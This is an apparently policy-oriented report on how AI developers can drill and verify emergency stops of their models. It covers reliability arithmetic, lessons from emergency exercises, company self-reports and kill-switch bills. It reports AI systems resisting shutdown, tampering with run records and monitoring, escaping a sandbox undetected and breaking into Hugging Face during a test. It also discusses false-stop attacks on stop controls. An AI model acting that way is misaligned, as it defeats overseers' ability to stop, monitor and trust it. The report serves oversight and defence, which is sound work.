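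Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, so a stop control should not need the model's cooperation. Engineers can reasonably ask an agent to finish its current step and stop, since this leaves less unfinished work, but they should set a short deadline and stop the agent from outside if it passes. They can end its processes from the host machine, cancel its credentials at the service that issued them, and cut its connections at a gateway the agent can't change. OpenAI has added technical controls intended to keep its research workloads from altering their own network boundaries. A drill can test the deadline and the outside controls with a scripted agent that ignores every request to stop.

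Checks that the agents have stopped should also rely on records the agents can't alter. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal workloads.

Even a stop control that works perfectly can't be used until an alarm goes off. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a model can reach), Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning. The model had its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A drill that starts with a planted alarm doesn't test detection, so although it is good evidence about people and machinery, it is weak evidence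 about whether they could stop a system that is trying to avoid them.

### How a surprise drill can do harm

Every planted alarm adds to the load on people who may already get too many. On the less sensitive setting above, one planted alarm a month would raise monthly pages only from 26 to 27, but one a day would more than double them. Controllers can keep the number low by drilling different shifts in turn. They should plant alarms in busy weeks too, because they also want to test how tired staff respond.

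Staff may also resent the deception. An engineer who spends a night working on an emergency her managers invented may trust both them and the next alert less. The controllers should tell her it was a drill as soon as it ends, give her the time off she would get after a real incident, and leave her name out of the report. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep the officials who manage a bank's test from supervising that bank during the test, partly to make it a learning experience. Similarly, an engineer's line manager shouldn't assess her performance in a drill.

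Mistaking a real incident for a drill is more dangerous. Once staff know that some alarms are planted, they can easily dismiss a real one as probably another exercise. The developer can forbid staff to clear an alert for this reason, and can count any planted alarm cleared this way as missed. A real intruder might also be active during a drill, and responders could mistake the intruder's actions for the scripted agent's. The controllers should catch this, but only if their list is complete and one of them compares it with the live records throughout the drill.

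A drill can leave weaknesses behind, such as a decoy account that an attacker could use if nobody removes it. In European tests of banks, the testers must remove any back doors and malicious software they installed and securely delete the passwords they obtained, and the bank must count incomplete restoration among the risks of the test. An AI developer needs the same kind of clean-up, checked by someone who didn't set up the drill. The report may need two versions, because a list of the alarms staff missed would help an attacker.

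An intruder can also misuse the stop control itself. Someone who steals the incident lead's credentials could pause all 2,000 agents, including those that prepare medication lists at the two hospitals. If a rule pauses activity by default, an attacker can cause a pause without stolen credentials by producing an alarming event that is hard to explain within 30 minutes. For internal experiments, the main loss is research time, but a developer that applied the same rule to its public service would let attackers cut off its customers' access.

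A red team should try to trigger a false stop as well as to avoid a real one. It could phone the engineer on call, claim to be the chief executive and demand that she withdraw the model, while a controller waits to intercept the command. Requiring a second person's approval for the widest stops, or calling the executive back on a known number, would make this trick harder. But both take time, and in a real emergency the agents would keep working in the meantime. For narrow stops that staff can reverse within minutes, the developer can accept some risk of misuse and let one person act alone. Every use of a stop control should also alert a second member of staff, who can quickly check whether the person named in the log gave the order.

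## How much a passed drill proves

A passed drill shows that certain people stopped certain systems on one day. A developer wants to know how likely the stop is to work next time, perhaps on more routes, with a different engineer and a newer model. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate, which is usually less reassuring than the list of passes. The failure rates used here for AI stop controls are invented.

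### Many routes

Suppose a model has 12 deployment routes and the stop works on each with probability 0.95. If the routes fail independently of one another, the chance that all 12 stop is

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

If each control works 95% of the time, the developer would therefore leave the model running somewhere in almost half of its emergencies. For a 95% chance of a complete stop, each control would have to work about 99.6% of the time.

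Independence is the doubtful assumption, because the routes may share a login system, a network or one tired engineer. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants often use a beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of faults hits every component at once and the rest strike separately. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, treat the shared cause as one extra component that everything else depends on. Suppose that in 1% of emergencies a shared cause disables all 12 controls, and that each control also has a 4% chance of failing by itself. Each route still works about 95% of the time, but the chance of a complete stop becomes

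0.99 × 0.96¹² ≈ 0.61

This is slightly better than 0.54 because some of the failures now happen together. But the chance that nothing stops has risen from practically zero to 1%.

A shared cause of failure can make a backup much less useful. If a route has two independent controls that each fail 5% of the time, both fail in 0.25% of emergencies. If a shared cause also disables both controls in 1% of emergencies, both fail in about 1.2%, nearly five times as often. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a system needs two of its three components to work. Shared faults are only a tenth of all faults but account for about 87% of the chance that the system fails. After a successful drill, the planners should list what all the routes had in common and remove one of those things in the next drill.

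The stop controls are also used only after monitoring detects an incident and responders act on the alert. A drill that starts with a planted alarm doesn't test the monitoring. If monitoring misses 10% of incidents, responders wrongly dismiss 5% of the alerts they get, and the controls fail 5% of the time, the whole response fails in about 19% of incidents.

### Few trials

Now suppose a developer has run n drills and passed them all. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

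upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20.

| Clean drills | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1 year |
| 12 | 22% | 3 years |
| 30 | 9.5% | 7½ years |
| 59 | Just under 5% | Nearly 15 years |

Surgeons have a shortcut for estimating the highest plausible rate of a complication they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend dividing three by the number of patients, which works well above about 30 patients. By the same rule, 59 drills without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 5%, with 95% confidence. No developer will keep one model in service for the 15 years that 59 quarterly drills would take, but weekly drills on an internal agent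 would reach that number in under 14 months.

The bound is deliberately pessimistic, and a developer that passes 12 drills may have a true failure rate of only 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. For example, if a developer drills 12 routes separately and passes 12 times on each, the bound for every route is 22%. Multiplying the corresponding success rates gives 0.78¹², or a 5% chance of a complete stop, which is far too pessimistic. If each of the 12 drills had stopped all 12 routes together, the bound would apply directly to the complete stop, and the developer could put its chance of success at 78% or more. Stopping every route at once is more disruptive, but it tests the complete stop that the developer cares about.

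*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from existing knowledge and updating it with the new results. Suppose similar controls at the same developer have failed about one drill in ten, and the developer gives this experience the same weight as ten new drills. In the standard calculation, 12 clean drills then lower the estimated failure rate to 1 ÷ (10 + 12), or about 4.5%, with an upper bound of 13%. That bound is more useful for planning than the 22% calculated from the drills alone, but outsiders have to accept the starting assumption to rely on it, so the developer should publish both figures.

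Both methods assume that the drills are independent and resemble the emergency. Twelve successful stops by the same engineer on quiet Tuesday afternoons are much weaker evidence than 12 by different people at different hours. The developer also has to report every failure. One failure in 12 drills raises the upper bound from 22% to 34%. If the developer relabels the failed drill as a rehearsal and reports 11 clean ones, it can claim a bound of 24%.

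### Hidden faults

Like a chemical plant's shutdown valve, a stop control mostly sits idle. Faults in such systems may stay hidden until an emergency or a test, according to lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university. Engineers therefore calculate a system's average probability of failure on demand, which Lundteigen and Rausand show is equal to the share of time the system is out of action.

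Suppose faults arise at a steady rate λ, and a test at intervals of τ finds and removes every one. Immediately after a test, the control works. The chance that it has broken by some later time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in nearly a straight line from zero to λτ, and the next test returns it to zero. The average height of this sawtooth is half its peak:

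average chance of failure ≈ λτ ÷ 2

With 0.2 faults a year and one full test a year, the control is out of action without anybody knowing for an average of 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.10 of the time (0.094 without the straight-line approximation), or about five weeks a year. It would still pass 82% of its yearly tests, and it has a 45% chance of passing four in a row.

Now add monthly parallel tests that find 70% of the faults. The remaining 30% wait for the yearly full test:

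0.7 × 0.2 × (1/12) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.006

0.3 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.030

The total is about 0.036, mostly from faults the parallel tests can't find. This limits how much a developer can gain by running those tests more often.

| Schedule | Average chance that the control fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Full test every year | 0.100 |
| Full test every year, parallel test every month | 0.036 |
| Full test every year, parallel test every day | 0.030 |
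| Full test every six months, parallel test every month | 0.021 |
| Full test every three years, parallel test every month | 0.096 |

Adding a second full test each year helps more than running parallel tests daily instead of monthly. A developer that uses monthly parallel tests to justify putting off full tests for three years loses almost all the benefit of the parallel tests. Chemical plant operators face the same temptation to delay full tests when they use partial-stroke testing.

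The real figure will probably be worse. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg*, a paper from a maker of industrial control equipment, calls a fully effective test unrealistic. If even the yearly full test misses a tenth of the faults, the missed faults accumulate at 0.02 a year, and after three years there is about a 6% chance that one of them has disabled the control. Repairs also take time. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives formulas from an international safety standard that add the average repair time to half the test interval. At 0.2 faults a year, taking a month over each repair adds about 0.017 to the 0.036, an increase of nearly half.

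A more serious problem for AI is that the formula treats the timing of the fault as unrelated to the timing of the emergency. This is reasonable for a sticking valve, but an agent might revoke the responders' permissions just before doing something they would want to stop, so the control would fail when they need it. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend the measure for safety functions that operate independently of the equipment's ordinary control system. A developer should use it only for accidental faults, and only if the agents can't alter the stop control.

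### When to test again

A developer can rearrange the formula to choose a test interval. To keep the average chance of a hidden fault at 0.02, with 0.2 faults a year, it needs a full test every 2 × 0.02 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. It can estimate its own fault rate, λ, by dividing the number of faults found by the total years its controls have been in service. If three faults are found in 12 similar controls over a year, the rate is 0.25 faults a year for each control.

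Software faults, however, tend to come from changes to the model, an agent's tools or a partner's systems rather than from wear. Suppose all of the 0.2 faults a year come from changes, and the developer runs a full test one week after each change. Every fault then lasts a week, and the average chance of failure is 0.2 ÷ 52, or about 0.004, compared with 0.10 for yearly tests. If the test a week after each change is only a parallel test, with a full test once a year, the figure is about 0.033. A parallel test is much easier to arrange at short notice, but it leaves the chance of failure about eight times as high as a full test after each change would.

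Changes also invalidate part of the earlier record. If a developer has passed 12 drills but released a new model after the eighth, only the last four tested the current model, so the upper bound rises from 22% to 53%. Earlier drills of some controls may still count, since cutting a network cable works the same way whichever model is running. The developer should therefore record which model, tools and partners each drill covered. The following triggers would suit the invented service with 2,000 agents.

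| What has changed | What to repeat | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | The halt test on a replica, with a search for subagents, then a live stop of one internal agent | Before release, and within a week after it |
| A new agent product or tool | Isolation, and revocation of every credential the tool uses | Before customers get access |
| A new cloud partner, or new systems at an old one | A stop of that route, with the partner's own staff | Before the route carries much traffic |
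| A new login, scheduling or network system | Stops on every route that relies on it | Within a week |
| New people on the rota or in charge | A planted alarm, and a call to each stand-in | Within a month |
| A failed drill or a real emergency | The part that failed, then the whole stop | As soon as the repair is in place |
| Nothing the developer knows of | A live stop on each route | At least every quarter |

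The last row is there because passwords expire and partners reorganise without notice. Hospitals in England run exercises less often, with a communications exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year and a major live exercise every three years. That schedule may suit a hospital whose building and staff change gradually, but an AI developer could replace its main model several times between live exercises.

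### Whether exercises improve real performance

So far this section has treated drills as a measurement, but developers also hope they will make staff better at stopping AI systems. Research on disasters and health emergencies gives some support for this, but the research is weak and none of it concerns AI.

The most direct evidence comes from the bombing of Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, the region's health services had held a tabletop exercise, Elsa, and a day-long simulation, Socrates, in which ambulance crews and hospitals handled 187 imaginary casualties in real time. Both used the new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals that later guided the response to the bombing. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing,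 and interviewed 21 of them.

Staff who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training higher than other staff did, at 3.61 against 3.06. They didn't rate their own performance or their organisation's coordination significantly higher. Of the 28 people who had attended the Socrates exercise, 24 told the researchers it had made a difference, but only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa said the same. In interviews, one participant described keeping operating theatres free for head injuries because of what they had learned in the exercise. Another doubted whether they would have coped as well if six months had passed since the exercise.

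Skryabina and colleagues call this "strong objective evidence", which seems too generous. The respondents volunteered and graded themselves, and those who had practised may have remembered the exercise favourably. But the comparison could also understate the benefit, since staff who had missed the exercises worked beside colleagues who had attended, and followed their lead. The attack also closely resembled the rehearsed scenario. An AI developer can't count on an emergency that comes within two months of its last drill and matches it.

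Other studies rarely examine what happens in a real emergency. For their 2023 review, *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, Pek, Quah and colleagues found 20 studies of full-scale exercises published over two decades. All were observational, and only one examined what happened in an actual incident. Most assessed what people or organisations had learned, and some asked participants how they felt. The measures differed too much for the reviewers to combine them into one estimate. Skryabina et al. (2017) reviewed 86 studies and found that knowledge and confidence improved after health exercises, but it was unclear whether the gains lasted or helped in a real response.

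Newer reviews still don't establish whether exercises improve the response to real emergencies. Waring, Moisi and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning*, examined 31 studies and found that people learned more from realistic exercises that left time to correct mistakes and ended with a debriefing. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, included 15 studies, ten of which described a single exercise. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The reviewers call the effect on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research".

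Large emergencies are rare, which leaves researchers with too few cases for statistical tests, as *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* explains. AI developers could gather better evidence by drilling often, timing everything to the second, and choosing at random which on-call teams practise each month before testing all of them with the same planted alarm. This would still measure only performance in drills, but it would show whether practice helps and how quickly the benefit fades.

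*Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that cheap simulations give hospital staff many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises. A developer could therefore train people mainly on a replica and save live stops for finding faults that a replica can't reveal.

### Turning findings into repairs

Emergency services in Manchester had also staged a mock terrorist attack on a shopping centre in May 2016, a year before the bombing, with much worse results. Its early demands overwhelmed the police force's duty officer, who had to coordinate the response, and according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*, firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. The drill had exposed these problems, but nobody fixed them. After the real bombing, the duty officer again had too much to do, and firefighters took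 more than two hours to reach the arena. The Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports that the chair of the public inquiry called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity". By contrast, one hospital worker told Skryabina and colleagues that in the weeks after the 2017 exercises, staff had fixed simple problems that would have hindered the blood supply.

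British pandemic planning failed in a similar way and on a larger scale. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* describes Exercise Alice, a 2016 rehearsal for an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a study of quarantine, but the health department never assigned them to anyone. Exercise Cygnus, later that year, involved more than 950 people and yielded 22 detailed lessons on pandemic flu. A new board was supposed to act on them, and its existence reassured a later health secretary, but it then went a year without meeting. When Covid arrived, Scotland had not completed eight of the 22 recommendations. The Inquiry concluded that exercise reports had become "an end in themselves".

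The evidence for reviewing what happened is better than the evidence for exercises as a whole. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* cites an analysis of 46 studies in which teams and individuals who held debriefings performed about 25% better on average than those who didn't. The studies' performance measures ranged from simulators and games to self-ratings, and according to the paper there is no known systematic research on after-action reviews in public health emergencies. A debriefing can change how people behave next time, but someone still has to fix technical faults such as expired passwords.

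Every finding in an after-action review needs an owner, a deadline and a retest that would fail if the fault were still there. The retest is necessary because an owner can honestly believe a repair worked when it didn't. Suppose a live drill on the invented service produces three findings.

| Finding | Quick fix | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's permission to halt agents had expired | Renew it | Check every day that everyone on the rota can use every stop control | Let one test account expire and see whether the check catches it |
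| The cloud partner's night engineer waited 25 minutes for a manager | Get the manager's mobile number | Have the partner authorise its night engineer in writing | Call at night and stop the route for ten minutes |
| A scheduled job restarted 40 agents | Delete the job | Make the scheduler refuse to start agents during a stop | Plant a new job and halt the agents again |

The quick fixes are necessary, but each would let a similar failure happen again. Researchers on organisational learning use the term "single-loop learning" for correcting a process without changing the assumptions behind it. The repairs in the table address those assumptions, such as the belief that somebody would notice when a permission lapsed.

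Until a retest succeeds, the control is out of action and the developer knows it. In industrial safety calculations, this downtime counts against the system only if the plant keeps running. A developer can likewise pause the agents on the affected route, slow them down, or post someone who can stop them another way. If it leaves them running at full speed, the executive who would order a real stop should accept that risk in a signed permission with an end date.

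The same executive should see the list of open findings every month, including which owners are late. A finding should stay on the list even if its owner changes jobs or the company replaces the model. The new model may have removed the fault, but someone has to run the retest to find out. If the new model fails the retest, the finding stays open with its original date, so that a fault found in March doesn't look new in September.

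Greater Manchester's emergency services now retest some of their repairs very often. In the month of the bombing, they set up a shared radio channel for police, fire and ambulance, and their control rooms test it three times a day, according to the Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service. In November 2017 they held an exercise without warning the participants. A developer could also retest its most important repairs often by having each night shift start by stopping one harmless internal agent, so that a lapsed permission would go unnoticed for hours instead of months.

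## Judging whether a developer is prepared

A developer can time its own drills, count the agents still running afterwards and retest each repair. A regulator, an insurer or a hospital deciding whether to rely on that developer sees almost none of these results. Publicly, they will mostly find companies' claims that they can stop their models, and very few records of attempts to do so.

### What companies report about themselves

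The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, puts the question to companies directly. It grades leading developers in its AI Safety Index, sends them a questionnaire for each edition and publishes their answers. On emergency response, a company can tick any of five items:

- It can roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, and has successfully tested this in the past 12 months, including on models in internal use.
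- It can quickly tighten safeguards or restrict capabilities such as web browsing worldwide, and has tested this in the past 12 months too.
- It has held at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the past 12 months.
- It has a written emergency plan, with a threshold for using it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
- It has a 24-hour protocol and contacts at government agencies for particular kinds of risk, such as biological or cyber.

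The institute used the same wording in July 2025 and July 2026.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in 2025) | Four items, all except the live drill | All five items |
| OpenAI | "Other", with a written statement | "Other", with nearly the same statement |
| xAI | Rollback and restriction | No published answers |
| Anthropic | No published answers | "Other", with links to three documents |
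| Google DeepMind | No published answers | Answered other questions, but not this one |
| Meta | No published answers | Answered other questions, but not this one |

These are self-reports without dates, times or logs. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is the only company that ticked every item, and it added the live drill in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition. The item's wording, "full live emergency response drill/simulation", is so broad that Z.ai may have switched off its public model, or its staff may have spent an afternoon responding to scripted events in a mock environment.

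Z.ai's other answers are a reason for caution about its answer on drills. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had published a safety framework and was implementing it. A year later it said it had no official published framework yet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, and Z.ai isn't among them, so the earlier answer was probably wrong. Whoever filled in the form may have honestly misread the question, but they could have misread the item about drills as well.

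OpenAI ticked no boxes and gave an example instead. It said it could roll back models globally and had done so successfully with GPT-4o. That rollback happened, and thousands of customers saw it, but it doesn't meet the institute's criterion because returning users to the old version took about 24 hours, twice the limit, and by July 2026 the event was more than 14 months old. OpenAI had changed "within the last year" to "last year" in its statement. It also described escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, but it didn't mention a drill in either year.

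Anthropic linked to its scaling policy, a compliance framework and its transparency pages, so readers have to work out which items it would have ticked. Its answers elsewhere in the survey refer to Claude Opus 4.7, so it probably wrote them before it released and withdrew Fable 5 in June. OpenAI also answered before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The 2026 survey therefore records what both companies were willing to claim shortly before their systems were tested in practice.

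xAI's answer from 2025 was an odd combination. It ticked the tested rollback and the tested restriction, but not the plan with a duty roster. By its own account, then, it had a working control but no formal arrangement for someone to use it at night.

A more basic weakness is that the five items don't include halting a model. A company could tick every box without ever having practised switching one off. The 12-hour limit also suits a chatbot better than a fleet of agents. In the invented service with 2,000 agents, 12 hours at full speed means

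2,000 × 60 × 12 = 1,440,000 actions

when the developer can check and reverse only 20,000.

Still, participation in the survey has grown, from three companies' answers in July 2025 to five in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, saying the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". The institute could make the next edition much more informative by asking for the date, the time to halt and the routes covered for each item a company ticks.

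### What companies have promised

Anthropic made one of the clearer commitments to practise in version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024. It said it would write procedures for pausing training, responding to a security incident involving model weights, and dealing with severe flaws in deployed models, including by restricting access in an emergency. It also said it would run exercises to make sure it was ready. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for safety drills and recommended at least one a year, so that staff could build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies.

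A tabletop exercise would have satisfied either promise. Neither company committed to stopping a live model or publishing the results, and both have since rewritten their policies. The Next Web reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and OpenAI announced another rewrite after the Hugging Face incident. A company can leave a drill out of the next version of its policy without announcing the change, so an auditor should compare the old and new versions.

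Other companies have written about stopping or reporting without mentioning drills. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 describes temporarily shutting a system down completely if letting it run would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states that the company aims to share information with governments when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious risk that the company hasn't dealt with. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal described in September 2026, requires the models to accept being shut down. This rule covers how a model should behave and gives no assurance that Microsoft's staff could stop a model that broke it.

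In the 2026 survey, Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, and Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs. OpenAI said, as it had a year earlier, that implementation was in progress. These answers are hard to compare because a company with a modest framework can finish implementing it sooner. Full implementation is evidence of shutdown drills only if the framework requires them.

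*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) looked for plans to keep control of a model that pursues its own goals. In July 2025 it found no such plan for Anthropic or DeepSeek, and only an early sketch without technical details for Google DeepMind.

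Both assessments cover public documents, so a low score can mean poor preparation or secrecy. A developer has good reason to keep some details of its stop controls private, since they would help an attacker. But a high score is at least as likely to be misleading, because a company can write an excellent plan and never try it. Reading the plan won't reveal problems such as an engineer's expired permission.

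A company gives better evidence that it is prepared by acting on its policy even when that sets back its own work. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #79* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused internal deployments of its Astra model that didn't meet new security standards. An auditor could ask for a list of those deployments, when each one stopped and the checks that confirmed it. The pause alone shows only that OpenAI was willing to give the order, but with those records it would also count as a live test of isolating or halting internal systems.

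### What the law requires

No AI law or bill described here would clearly require a developer to test whether it can stop its models. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Duty to be able to stop a model | Duty to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None, but large developers must publish how they respond to incidents | None |
| California's executive order of 18 September 2026 | Officials and advisers are working on recommendations | Under consideration | None announced |
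| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice, commitment on serious incidents | Voluntary | None, as it covers tracking and reporting | None |
| China's measures on generative AI | In force | Providers must remove or disable unlawful content and adjust the model if necessary | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 | Yes | None |
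| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Depends on standards still to come | Depends on standards still to come |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises a yearly shutdown drill in its framework is then legally required to hold one, but this also gives it a reason to remove the promise. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours.

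Under the EU code, a company must file its first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the report must include a timeline, the chain of events and the root cause, and the company must keep the documents for at least five years. If authorities publish these reports, they could become the best public source on how long developers actually take to halt a system. However, they will omit shutdowns that worked in time, because they will cover only incidents that became serious.

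China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power and finance networks, to regularly practise their emergency plans for security incidents. This requirement applies to an AI developer only if the authorities classify it as such an operator. The EU makes many large banks undergo secret test attacks on their live systems. So governments have been willing to require realistic tests where they think a failure would hurt the public.

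California may go further. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024, but Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that his order of 18 September revives the idea. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the proposals state officials are considering include an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models and independent verifiers inside AI companies, who would check the companies' safety frameworks and assess their evaluations. If California adopts both, it would make sense for the verifiers to watch someone use the shutoff.

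Under the White House accord, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The auditors will soon have to decide what counts as evidence that a company can stop a model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Feldgoise and colleagues list several recent proposals to require a kill switch, including Senate bill 5417. Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) shows in detail how such a requirement might work. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing.

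The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would require these companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider graduated steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version. Together, these controls are close to what a good drill would cover. But no provision requires companies to test any of them, and CISA's shutdown standards would be voluntary.

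Officials would check a shutdown only after an emergency. If they determined that a serious incident had occurred, they could order a company to act. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Officials would then verify this by audit, inspection or forensic review. The same check would be far more useful before an emergency, while the company still had time to fix any problems.

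The bill also contains a grace period, under which a technical defect that puts a company in breach doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer that runs a drill and finds a broken control can therefore fix it without a fine. As drafted, though, the grace period might equally protect a developer that never ran a drill and discovered the fault during an emergency. An amendment could limit the grace period to defects found in a test.

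Another provision, the bill's definition of an incident, may exclude the kind of event that the sponsors cite. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* presents the Hugging Face break-in as proof that safeguards should be mandatory. But the definition excludes anything within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The government could argue, probably correctly, that the test stopped being structured once the models left their controlled environment, but the company could dispute this while the agents were still running. The draft is dated 13 July 2026, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, which may explain the gap. The bill might also not cover a model that a company uses only internally, since it applies to technology that a company makes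 available to others.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations, including lacking a working control, and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day, either maximum fine would be more than its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the maximum fine would be about 1.5% of revenue for lacking a working control and 15% for disobeying an order. The government could also ask a court to compel the company to obey.

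### The case against mandatory switches

Giving the government the power to order a shutdown may do a lot of damage. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity for companies that build on a model. The proposal would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The company would have 48 hours to file and the Secretary five days to answer, so customers could be without the model for a week before anyone had reviewed the decision. An official might also order a shutdown for political reasons or on bad information.

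The switch may also fail in the case that worries people most, when an uncontrollable system has already escaped. FindLaw doubts that anyone could shut down such a system. A law that promised otherwise could make the public and the company less careful about preventing the escape. This warning is fair, but most of the stops in the recent record involved systems that the company still ran on its own machines or a partner's.

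Developers of open-weight models have a different complaint, because a strict duty to stop every copy would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Mistral, a French developer of such models, told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open-source efforts, and that letting a few companies decide privately what is safe is also a risk. The House bill could allow an exemption, because it requires the Secretary to consider how a company makes its weights available.

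Intruders can misuse stop controls, and a legal duty to have them would create more targets. Every large developer would have a universal switch, and the government would have a channel for sending orders.

These are serious objections to giving officials the power to order a shutdown, and some of them apply to requiring a universal switch. They are much weaker against requiring a developer to test the controls it already has. A legislature could require a developer to stop one internal agent system in live operation each year and publish how long it took to halt, without letting any official decide when to shut down a public model. Such a test would disrupt few customers, and it would expose a badly protected switch before a thief found it. The main danger is that companies would design their drills merely to satisfy the rule. A regulator could reduce that danger by choosing the system and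 the week itself.

### Outside observers

Leading developers already let outsiders examine their models before release. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI named the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several private testers. It also said it had begun a pilot with METR to regularly assess risks such as loss of control. Google DeepMind and Meta both named Apollo Research, among others. Z.ai, which ticked every item on emergency response, said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. These testers mostly study how a model behaves and how well its safeguards work. No company mentioned an outsider watching a shutdown in its answers on emergency response.

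The terms on which a developer invites observers matter as much as the invitation itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish pre-release test results, and that it has the final say over what goes into its own safety reports. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its reports. No company ticked the survey option for promising in advance to publish an independent report without redactions. Some secrecy is reasonable, and METR has said that OpenAI's edits to one of its reports didn't change the conclusions. For a shutdown drill, both sides could agree beforehand that the observer may publish the pass criterion, the time to halt and the result without the developer's approval, and that the developer may remove details that would help an attacker.

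Observers should take their own measurements as far as possible. An auditor could send a test message once a minute on every deployment route, as Willison did on one route when Fable 5 went offline. The auditor could use accounts the developer can't identify. The messages would cost almost nothing and would time the shutdown without relying on the developer's clock. A second observer should sit with the people searching for agents inside the company, and a third should be at the cloud partner.

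Auditors can also make small checks without a drill. Suppose that 20 people are on the rota and two of them have lost their permission to halt the agents. An auditor who picks five people at random and asks each to show the permission has only a 45% chance of finding the problem:

1 − (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19) ≈ 0.45

With ten people, the chance is 76%. Since each check takes a minute or two, the auditor may as well do all 20.

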